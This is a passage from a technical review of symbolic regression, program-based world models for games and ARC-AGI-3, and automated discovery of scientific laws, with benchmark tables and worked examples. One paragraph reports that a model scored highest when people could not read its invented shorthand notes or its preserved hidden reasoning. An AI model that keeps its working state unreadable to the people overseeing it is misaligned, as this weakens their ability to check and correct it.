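The researchers tested both on towns that were not in the training data, using four measures of accuracy in each state. The most probable formula beat Deep Gravity in 21 of the 24 comparisons. It beat a random forest with the same 39 inputs in 13 and lost in 11, effectively a tie. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the four measures use the same predictions. Deep Gravity did best on the field's usual measure, the overlap between predicted and actual flows. That measure depends mostly on the largest flows,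 and Deep Gravity's lead on it was not statistically significant. Its developers had designed it for travel within small areas, but when Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25-kilometre squares in New York State, the formulas were the most accurate on all four measures.

One of the two formulas they examined closely was

$$T = A\left(1 + B\,\frac{m_o m_d + C m_d + D}{d^{\alpha}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

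The formula resembles the gravity model, although nothing in the program favoured that form. The $C m_d$ term lets the flow between two towns differ by direction. The 1 inside the brackets keeps $T$ from falling below $A$, which is between 58 and 106 travellers depending on the state. This may help with small flows, which the gravity models and Deep Gravity underestimated, sometimes by orders of magnitude. But this minimum cannot be right for two distant villages. It probably arises because the dataset left out pairs of towns with no travel between them. A reader can quickly spot this problem in the formula, whereas finding it in Deep Gravity would take targeted tests.

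The formulas also worked in six new states. After the researchers refitted the constants, the formulas were as accurate as in the original states. Random forests can't be refitted this way, so the researchers averaged the predictions of the six original forests for comparison. The formulas beat the forests on three of the four measures and tied on the other. They were still significantly more accurate when the researchers averaged the formulas' predictions over the original states too.

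The data support the general gravity-like pattern better than any particular formula. Of 105 sampled formulas, 17% contained only gravity-like terms, 70% combined them with other terms, and 13% had no gravity-like terms. Giving the program all 39 inputs made no statistically significant difference, because most of them rise and fall with population. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues suggest that simple formulas work here because individual differences cancel out across large populations, and that predicting individual trips might require a more complicated model.

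### How often the search succeeds

Aldeia and colleagues note that finding the best formula is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently. With three variables, one constant and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 176 million ways to write a formula with five operations, though many are equivalent. With ten operations, there are about 74 quadrillion. Going from three variables to 39 multiplies the number of five-operation formulas by a million. Having more possible formulas increases the computation needed much more than the data needed.

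SRBench, the first large comparison of search methods, tested 14 symbolic regression methods and seven standard machine-learning models on more than 200 datasets in 2021. Other researchers later pointed out that about half of the datasets without a physics equation belonged to one artificial family, and that the physics data did not resemble real measurements.

For the benchmark's 2025 successor, Aldeia and colleagues ran each of 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Each run had up to six hours to choose settings and one hour to train on a single processor core, although most of the datasets had no more than 1,000 rows. No method was best on every dataset. In Aldeia's fuller results, most formulas had fewer than 50 symbols. EQL had the best average rank for accuracy but ranked 20th for how short its formulas were, and the runner-up for accuracy ranked 24th. Only Rils-Rols was in the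 top ten for both. The successor did not include ordinary neural networks or random forests, so it does not show how much accuracy people give up by insisting on a formula.

Twelve of the datasets came from science, with between 6 and 236 data points each. Only one method recovered a known law, and only on one dataset, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period of their pulsations. For the six planets known to Kepler, the result closest to Kepler's law in accuracy and length was

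$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$$

where $a$ is the planet's distance from the Sun. This fits almost perfectly. But $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, so after converting the units back, the formula cannot give an orbital period longer than about 37 years. Uranus, which Kepler did not know about, takes 84. The test was harsh, because a quarter of the planets were held back for checking and the researchers had rescaled all variables to have mean zero, which makes Kepler's law longer to write.

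*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark in which every dataset has a known formula. It tested 15 methods on 50 noise-free problems, allowing each method three hours per problem. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy within the training range | Accuracy outside it | Match to the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS (tree search) | 77.9 | 73.4 | 42.2 |
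| PySR | 70.3 | 66.3 | 44.6 |
| FePySR (neural network plus PySR) | 59.8 | 55.5 | 48.1 |
| Operon | 38.9 | 30.6 | 25.1 |

In the last column, a formula equivalent to the true one scores 100 and any other scores at most 50. The language model Claude Opus 5 judged whether formulas were equivalent. FePySR's average, the highest of the 15 methods, implies that it recovered the true formula in fewer than half of its runs. A method that uses a language model to propose equations scored between PySR and Operon in all three columns. Noise cannot explain these failures to recover the true formula, so the search was probably the main obstacle. The rankings are less certain, because each method ran with its default or recommended settings, and Operon might do better after tuning.

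Neither of these recent benchmarks included the Bayesian machine scientist, so the evidence for it comes mainly from its developers. It is also unclear how well any of these methods work when no short formula exists. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well formulas can approximate, for example, the solution of a differential equation when that solution has no known closed form.

### Turning a trained network into a formula

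A trained network can make the search for a formula easier by breaking the problem into parts. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and co-authors did this with a graph neural network, which describes a system as objects that interact in pairs. One small network calculates a "message" for each pair, such as two planets, and another uses the sum of an object's messages to predict how it moves. After training the networks, the researchers used symbolic regression to find a formula for each one from its inputs and outputs. If each of the two parts has a million candidate formulas, searching them separately means checking two million formulas instead of a trillion combinations.

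This process, called distillation, gives up some of the efficiency of formulas because someone must first collect enough data to train a network, then train it. The formula also reproduces the network's mistakes. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but the formulas fitted to the forces it predicted were nonsense. The messages may not correspond to physical quantities either, since a network can spread a force across several numbers in any mixture unless its design limits how many it can use.

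Yu and colleagues' system, Deflex, first trains a network on many synthetic formulas. It then trains several copies of this network, joined in sequence, on the real data, and searches for a formula for each copy. Across six systems, including gas particles and flocks of birds, Yu and colleagues report that Deflex was up to seven times as efficient as the best existing methods. On simpler laws, such as conservation of momentum, SINDy and Operon took about as long as Deflex and were sometimes faster. The sevenfold figure excludes the initial training, which people could reuse for other problems. Aldeia points out that the 2025 benchmark also excluded the time and energy spent pre-training transformer-based methods.

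### Extrapolation

A formula found from data can be badly wrong outside the training range unless it is correct. All 15 methods in *SymbolicArena* were less accurate outside the range than within it. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (Ramlan and Kronberger, November 2025) tested whether predictions from a second model could improve accuracy outside the range.

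They found the 10% of training points with the fewest neighbours and created new inputs by adding noise to those points. A "teacher" model predicted the output for each new input. They added these synthetic examples to the real data, about one for every nine real points, and retrained a "student" model. Both teacher and student could be a neural network, a random forest, PySR's most accurate formula or the formula chosen using PySR's score. Four options for each role and six datasets made 96 combinations.

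The student's error in the sparse regions fell in 52 of the 96 cases, barely more than half, and 43 of these improvements were statistically significant. The effects varied widely. With a neural network as teacher, the error of the formula that PySR selected fell by about 50% on one dataset and rose by 31% on another. One pairing, in which PySR's most accurate formula taught the one selected by the score, reduced the error on all six datasets, but by less than 1% on the red wine data.

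These mixed results are not surprising, because the teacher has no measurements that the student lacks. A random forest, for example, predicts a constant beyond the range of its data. Training on those predictions can keep a formula from curving wildly, but it adds no information about the true curve. Ramlan and Kronberger suggest training the formula with and without synthetic data, then keeping whichever version is more accurate on held-out data from the well-covered region, because accuracy there nearly always predicted accuracy in the sparse regions.

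Known facts can supply information that the data lack. Ramlan and Kronberger cite earlier work in which Kronberger and others required formulas to have certain shapes, such as always rising as a particular input increases. Those formulas generalised better outside the training data, especially when the data were noisy.

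## Programs as models of an environment

A program can state a rule such as "the door opens only for a player who has the key" in a line or two, while a formula for it would be awkward, because programs can contain conditions, objects and memory. If the program also predicts what each action will do, a computer can use it to simulate long sequences of actions before taking any of them. Researchers have tested this idea mostly in games, where it is easy to count how much experience each method needs.

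### Writing, testing and repairing the program

The agent first takes a few actions and records each transition as the state, the action, the next state and any reward. It writes a program that predicts the next state, runs the program on every recorded transition, and repairs it wherever the prediction was wrong. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that the program predicts will reach the goal. The agent follows this plan until it succeeds or observes something the program did not predict, in which case it repairs the program again.

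Imagine a row of five squares that contain, from left to right, a key, the player, nothing, a door and the goal. After one step to the right, the program might be:

```python
def next_state(player, has_key, action):
    target = neighbour(player, action)
    if target in WALLS:
        return player, has_key
    return target, has_key or target == KEY
```

This program treats the door as an ordinary square, so the planner finds the goal two more steps to the right. But on the next step the player does not move, although the program predicted that it would now be standing in the doorway. The agent adds two lines:

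```python
def next_state(player, has_key, action):
    target = neighbour(player, action)
    if target in WALLS:
        return player, has_key
    if target == DOOR and not has_key:      # new
        return player, has_key              # new
    return target, has_key or target == KEY
```

Treating the door as a wall would explain both transitions equally well, but then no plan could reach the goal. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) breaks such ties with an optimism requirement, under which the program must fit the record and also allow some plan that earns a reward. With the new rule, the planner finds a route two steps left to the key and then four steps right to the goal. If keys don't open doors in this game, the plan fails and the agent has another observation to explain.

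Optimism also limits how long the learning can take. In a world without randomness, let $D$ be the largest number of actions the agent could need to get from one state to another. Let $K$ be the largest number of observations that are independent, meaning that some permitted program fits all the others but not that one. Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect planner, whose permitted programs include the true one, reaches the goal within

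$$D\,(K+1)$$

actions. Each failed plan takes at most $D$ actions and adds an independent observation. With $D = 20$ and $K = 5$, the limit is 120 actions.

### Theory-based reinforcement learning

Before language models could write reliable code, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMPA, an agent that describes games in a small special-purpose language. A description lists the types of object, how each type moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten types of object, the language allows more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ games, but identifying one takes only about 125 bits of information, and a single collision can rule out a large share of the candidates. EMPA therefore makes some plans solely to bring together types of object that it has not yet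 seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. The people saw only coloured blocks and were given no rules except which keys they could press. The researchers also tested two deep reinforcement learning systems, DDQN and Rainbow, in which a network learns through trial and error which actions lead to reward. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step.

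EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In one game, the player had to fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding moving creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

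Tsividis and colleagues do not present the two networks as serious models of human learning, because the networks start without the knowledge that people bring to a new game. Beyond such knowledge, EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, and the games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, so it faced almost no misspecification. EMPA also relied on planned exploration. When the researchers replaced this with random actions, EMPA failed badly on many games, even though it could still learn the same kind of program.

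### Language models as programmers

WorldCoder replaced the special-purpose language with Python and used the language model GPT-4 to write and debug the code. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the advantage of having the language model write a program, rather than make the predictions itself, is that people can inspect the program and rerun it independently.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder used about 400,000 language-model tokens, which cost about $15, and then needed no further calls to the language model to play. It could not solve levels with five or more boxes because its planner could not search far enough. *Learning Abstractions for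 Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes an agent that addresses this weakness by also learning higher-level actions, and reports substantially better sample efficiency than WorldCoder's.

Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent, but it was essential in AlfWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to do tasks like heating food and putting it away. WorldCoder typically earned its first reward in AlfWorld after about 20 exploratory steps, and its program grew to more than 250 lines.

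A single program becomes hard to write when many things happen at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used hundreds of small programs instead, each of which covers one rule, such as "touching a skull kills the player". If program $i$ gives the next observation $o$ a probability $p_i(o)$, the combined prediction is

$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

where training sets the weights $\theta_i$. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the player moves left because someone pressed the left key, and has a weight of 1. Another gives a 90% chance that the player stays put because there is a wall, and has a weight of 2. The products are $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$ for moving and $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$ for staying, so the combined model gives a 90% chance of staying. A program with no opinion spreads its probability evenly and changes nothing. Training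 removes programs whose weights become very small.

The researchers tested PoE-World on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a harder version of each. PoE-World received a demonstration of less than a minute in each original game and then played for at most 3,000 steps. The table compares it with WorldCoder and with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Steps of practice | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new map |
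|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the difference in points in a game played to 21, so PoE-World still lost heavily. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the key, which never happened with PPO or in the demonstration. PoE-World's planner succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original map and four of nine on the new one. PoE-World thus learned faster from little data, but PPO became much better at Pong with more practice.

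### Games with opponents and hidden cards

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five random matches. Gemini translated the rules into Python, and software turned the recorded moves into tests that the code had to pass. A tree search chose each move by using the code to simulate 1,000 continuations. Its opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly.

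The program-based player won at least as often as Gemini in nine of ten games, including some the researchers had invented. In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and played about as well as the same search using the correct code. Both players used the same language model, so its prior knowledge cannot explain the difference. The combination of program and search can explain it, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

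A program that passes the tests may still not be good enough to play with. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the result on two simple games, then showed that a program can predict random matches accurately and still lose. Rare rules are an obvious danger. If a rule matters in one of every 1,000 random moves, a record of 200 moves has an 82% chance of never showing it, but a strong opponent may use it in every match.

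### ARC-AGI-3 and the leading agents of 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a harder test made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal from what they see. Agents score higher for completing more levels and for taking fewer actions compared with people, up to a maximum of 100%.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extended WorldCoder to these games. Its agent keeps some hypotheses in ordinary language and turns them into Python when the evidence is good enough. It also counts the effects of each action on each type of object. In a game without randomness, mixed results mean that the model is missing a variable. For example, if walking into a door fails three times and succeeds twice, the agent looks for a difference between the two cases, such as whether it had a key. On the 25 public games, OPINE-World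 scored 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5, while the two language models alone scored 1.5% and 0.5%. Removing the count of effects lowered the score by about 20 points.

Language models soon closed most of this gap themselves. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. These models can write explicit programs but do not need to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2, wrote compact notes about objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented. The notes resembled code, but no computer could run them. When Astra could run code, it wrote simulators and planners for each game, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

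Astra scored highest in a set-up where people could not read everything it remembered. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only visible notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The second set-up was cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000. It also managed long conversations differently, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to readability alone. But the result shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar environment very well without giving people a complete, readable account of it.

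Explicit programs are more common among agents that outside developers build around these language models. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the top three agents on the public games have reported scores between 99% and 100%. Sergey Rodionov's agent builds and checks a Python model of the game, Tycho can delegate that work to a separate builder, and Retrodict requires its hypotheses to reproduce the recorded history. Some other agents that use executable models did much worse, including one that scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000.

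### Does the saving come from the program or from prior training?

WorldCoder needed about 20,000 times fewer actions in Sokoban than deep reinforcement learning, but this count leaves out what GPT-4 had learned from its training data, which almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban. In the key-and-door example, the record contains no evidence that keys open doors, but a language model would infer this from what it had learned about other games.

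The limit of $D(K+1)$ actions depends on which programs count as candidates. A Python program can list a separate outcome for every action in every state. If all such programs are candidates, $K$ is the number of entries in the list, so using Python does not by itself reduce the data needed. Learning is fast because the language model proposes plausible programs first. In EMPA, which had no language model, the designers supplied this prior knowledge by restricting the language in which programs could be written.

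However, prior knowledge alone was not enough. An agent that had the same pretrained knowledge but reasoned in words before each action solved only 15% of basic Sokoban levels. Tang and colleagues also added pairs of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule that is not part of ordinary Sokoban. WorldCoder learned the rule and used the teleporters to finish levels faster.

The most direct ablation is more recent and less favourable to programs. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared versions of an agent introduced in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). All the versions could run code at any time. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game, the second also had to maintain a program, and the third was also repeatedly asked to simplify its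 program. The full version added a fixed program structure and tools for checking that the program reproduced every recorded frame exactly. The table gives scores on the 25 public games.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program | Token cost of the checked version relative to the written one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
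| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 | 3.4 times |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings that tested it. Adding simplification and checks gave the best score in every row, but a better language model with more reasoning usually helped more. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with only a written description and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 58.9% with the written description, so most of OPINE-World's improvement over the bare model's 0.5% probably does not depend on maintaining a program.

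Rodionov ran each version only once per game, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the simplified version scored 100. One such failure lowers the 25-game average by almost four points, more than the gap between some versions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so their training data may include material about those games. Because the written-description agent could still write temporary scripts, the study measures the value of maintaining a program, not of code in general.

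None of these experiments removes the pretraining while keeping the program-writing loop, so it is unclear exactly how much of the saving comes from each. The evidence suggests that programs helped most when language models were weak at planning, and that better models now do much of the same work without having to maintain a program.

Computing often costs more per game than the low number of actions suggests. Rodionov's best agent cost a reported $400 for 25 games, or $16 each, and Tycho cost about $119 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The median game in Rodionov's study took nearly four and a half hours. The agents' costs exclude training the language models, which developers can spread over many other uses.

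### Where the method breaks down

WorldCoder, EMPA and PoE-World all need a list of objects as input. For PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to modify the object detector by hand for each Atari game, so testing more than a few games was impractical. Agents for ARC-AGI-3 can find the objects themselves, but each frame is a clean grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Objects are harder to identify in a camera image, where there are shadows and blur and some objects partly hide others. A program that receives the wrong objects will make wrong predictions even if its rules are correct.

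Continuous motion and contact are difficult for a different reason. The repair loop works best when a prediction is either exactly right or clearly wrong. With a real robot, every prediction is slightly off, and the agent has to decide which errors show that a rule is missing. AlfWorld avoids the problem by treating "pick up the cup" as a single action that succeeds or fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted a rough downward path instead of modeling the physics of landing. On random frames from the game, it predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time. The researchers then added rules that excluded physically impossible scenes, which hardly changed this accuracy but raised the number of successful plans from two in nine to five in nine.

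When some information is hidden, the program has to infer the state as well as predict how it changes. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second program that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. This worked well for a small version of poker, which needed about four calls to Gemini. For gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the system reached its limit of 500 calls, and its code predicted only 75% of test transitions correctly. The system still played at least as well as Gemini playing directly, but only because Gemini was so poor at the game. When the training records no longer revealed the hidden cards afterwards, the guesses about them in gin rummy passed only about 10% of the tests.

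A program can also become too long for people to read. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. WorldCoder's program is easy to read but wrong, because it lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist. A person can understand each small rule in PoE-World's program, but to predict what the model will do, they have to work out how hundreds of weighted rules combine. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that splitting a model into parts does not require code, since neural networks can be split up too.

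Asking the agent to simplify its code may make the code shorter. In Rodionov's study, simplification raised the score in three of four settings, but it used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens as not simplifying. With the weakest model and least reasoning, it lowered the score, perhaps because the agent kept rewriting rules it had not yet understood.

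## Automated discovery of scientific laws and algorithms

Systems for automated scientific discovery propose hypotheses, choose experiments to test them, and revise the hypotheses when the results don't match. They collect their own evidence, as does an agent that learns a game by writing a program and choosing which actions to try. Symbolic regression programs, by contrast, work from a finished table of measurements that people supply.

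### Robot scientists and the choice of experiments

Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a laboratory robot, to study yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes code for the enzymes responsible. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes, grew strains that lacked those genes on various nutrients, and compared their growth with its predictions. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs by testing a sample of compounds, fitting a model of how chemical structure affects activity, and using the model to choose the next compounds to test.

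A small calculation shows why the choice of experiment matters. Suppose 16 genes are equally likely to code for an enzyme, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. If a share $p$ of the candidates predicts a yes, the experiment provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. An experiment that singles out one gene provides 0.34 bits, while one that splits the candidates in half provides a full bit. Four half-splitting experiments always find the gene. Testing one gene at a time takes 8.4 experiments on average. With 1,024 candidates, the numbers are 10 and about 512.

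Choosing experiments at random can also work well. If each experiment randomly splits the candidates into two roughly equal groups, finding the right candidate takes about 5.3 experiments for 16 candidates and 11.3 for 1,024. Careful selection therefore helps most when typical experiments are uninformative or when their prices differ. In 2004, King and colleagues tested a forerunner of Adam that chose experiments by weighing expected information against the price of the chemicals. This cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

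### Language models that propose equations

Genetic programming changes formulas at random. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests LLM-SR, a method in which a language model proposes the changes instead. Given a description of the problem, the model writes candidate equations as short Python functions, leaving the constants blank. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants to the data and scores each function. The best functions go into several separate populations, and the next prompt includes some of them for the model to improve on. For a spring with an unknown extra force, the model can start with the standard terms for stiffness and friction, which leaves only the extra term to find.

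A language model may also have memorized the answer, since older benchmarks consist largely of textbook equations. LLM-SRBench is designed to prevent this in two ways. For 111 problems, Shojaee and colleagues solved a known equation for a different variable, which gives a less familiar formula. Another 128 problems combine standard terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include the usual $-kA^2$, where $A$ is a concentration, and an invented saturation term, $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$. When the researchers withheld the data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct formula for 7% of the rearranged equations, but for fewer than 2% of those with invented terms.

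When given data, the best method found the right formula for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented equations, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini found the right formula for an average of about 14% across the four scientific fields. Many of the wrong formulas still gave accurate predictions. In materials science, LLM-SR with a small Llama model predicted every test point to within 10% on 88% of the problems but found the correct formula for only 4%.

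This gap was still large in 2026. In *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 build a library of numerical tools, then trained a small open model to use them. Their system predicted every test point to within 1% on 79% of the problems with invented terms, and to within 0.1% on 71%. These figures measure how closely the predictions fit the data. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) instead scored several other systems on whether they had found the right formula. None exceeded 13%, and PySR, which uses no language model, reached 5%.

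The low scores are uncertain because another language model decides whether two formulas are equivalent. In Shojaee and colleagues' check, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's on 94.6% of formulas, but an error rate of 5% could account for a noticeable part of a single-digit score. It is also unclear how much scientific knowledge the benchmark requires. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that a fixed list of terms, chosen without knowledge of the science, covers a large fraction of the invented equations.

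### Experiments in worlds with altered laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose its own experiments. It alters 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, with the units of the constant adjusted to match. A model that answers with Newton's law therefore gets it wrong. Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the model sets the masses and the distance and is given the force. In the harder ones, it is given only the behaviour of a larger system, such as the motion of an orbiting body, and must work out the force from that.

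The table shows the percentage of laws that each model recovered. The 2026 results come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested lighter models than the leading ones of that year.

| Model | Simple changes, law on its own | Largest changes, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 16.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
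| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 96.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 90.7 | 17.6 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (2026) | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 94.4 | 16.7 | 72.1 |

EpiCompass, a method from Yu and colleagues, keeps a written record of hypotheses and marks which observations support or contradict each one. It generates four new candidates at a time and picks the most promising. With a third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it raised the overall score from 46.6% to 60.9%. The largest part of that gain, about seven points, came from generating and choosing among candidates. The record also reduced how often the model identified evidence that contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway, from 15.7% of runs without EpiCompass to 9.5% with it.

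Zheng and colleagues' tests had no measurement noise by default. Adding noise at a level of only 0.0001 lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. Letting models run code helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones, which tended to use the code to refine an early guess. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the strong models stopped exploring too soon, but their evidence is only a correlation.

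In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tried to prevent this by separating the two stages. A language model proposes formulas, ordinary software chooses the measurements, and a language model given a fresh prompt then writes the final law from the results. On NewtonBench tasks of medium difficulty, this cut the average number of measurements from 43 to 9 for GPT-4.1, and the share of laws recovered rose from 38% to 43%. Part of the reduction came from a limit of four measurements at a time, which the ordinary agents did not have.

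Selecting measurements where the proposed formulas disagreed most was no better at recovering laws than selecting them at random. With GPT-4.1, random selection found 11 of 24 laws, and selection by each of two disagreement scores found 10. A likely reason is that almost any measurement here is very informative. Each of Adam's yes-or-no results provides at most one bit, but an exact number from a noise-free simulator can rule out nearly every wrong formula at once, so the harder part is thinking of the right one.

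### The newest models on unfamiliar laws

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 118 problems from current research. In one version, a model receives real data and tries to beat the best published formula. In the other, the researchers add a plausible new term to a published formula and build a simulator from it, with noise modelled on the real data. The model has to find the altered formula by experimenting with the simulator.

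| Model | Fit to new real data (50 = best published formula) | Scientific constraints met, % | Recovery of the altered law (50 = published part only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini in none. All the models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a medium setting, so they could probably score higher.

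To measure memorization, Huang and colleagues asked each model to write the published formula from the variable names alone. Memorization helped the models recover the published part of an altered law, which they did on average in 92% of the problems whose formulas every model had memorized, compared with 61% where none had. But they recovered the full altered law in only 12% to 13% of problems, whether or not they had memorized the original. GPT-6 still found 39% of the altered laws whose originals no model had memorized, which is good evidence that it was using the data.

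Fit was again a poor guide to scientific validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. One well-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

### Predicting orbits without using Newton's law

Discovery systems write down their laws, but a network that only predicts has to be tested to see whether it has learned any. Vafa and colleagues developed a test of whether their orbit transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which they trained it further on small datasets for related tasks and looked at how it generalised. In one experiment, they made 100 datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organises orbits by these quantities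 should treat similar orbits similarly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. This is consistent with the nonsensical force laws it produced.

Networks trained on the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. Networks that generalised more in line with the true board also adapted better to new questions about it.

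The orbit study shows that a model can predict accurately without learning a law that carries over to other tasks, but it does not rule out learning such a law through training on prediction. With the smaller set of changes described earlier, Liu and colleagues produced a network from which they could read the force. Vafa and colleagues also cite a graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravity after its designers built in his laws of motion.

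The force test was also harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a model can learn almost nothing about that mass from the planet's path, because mass cancels out of the equation for acceleration. The model that passed the test had received the true masses. The difficulty of inferring mass could explain why the transformer got the effect of mass wrong, but it does not readily explain a force law that does not depend on distance.

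### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The same combination of a language model and an automatic test can discover algorithms. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, people write a test and most of a program, and a language model repeatedly rewrites one short function. Software runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. LLM-SR searches in much the same way.

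One problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, so that no three chosen points lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a function that gives every point a priority. Fixed code then goes through the points in that order and adds each one that does not complete a line. In eight dimensions, this method found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest set known before. A computer can easily verify the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, that the third point on their line is not also in the set.

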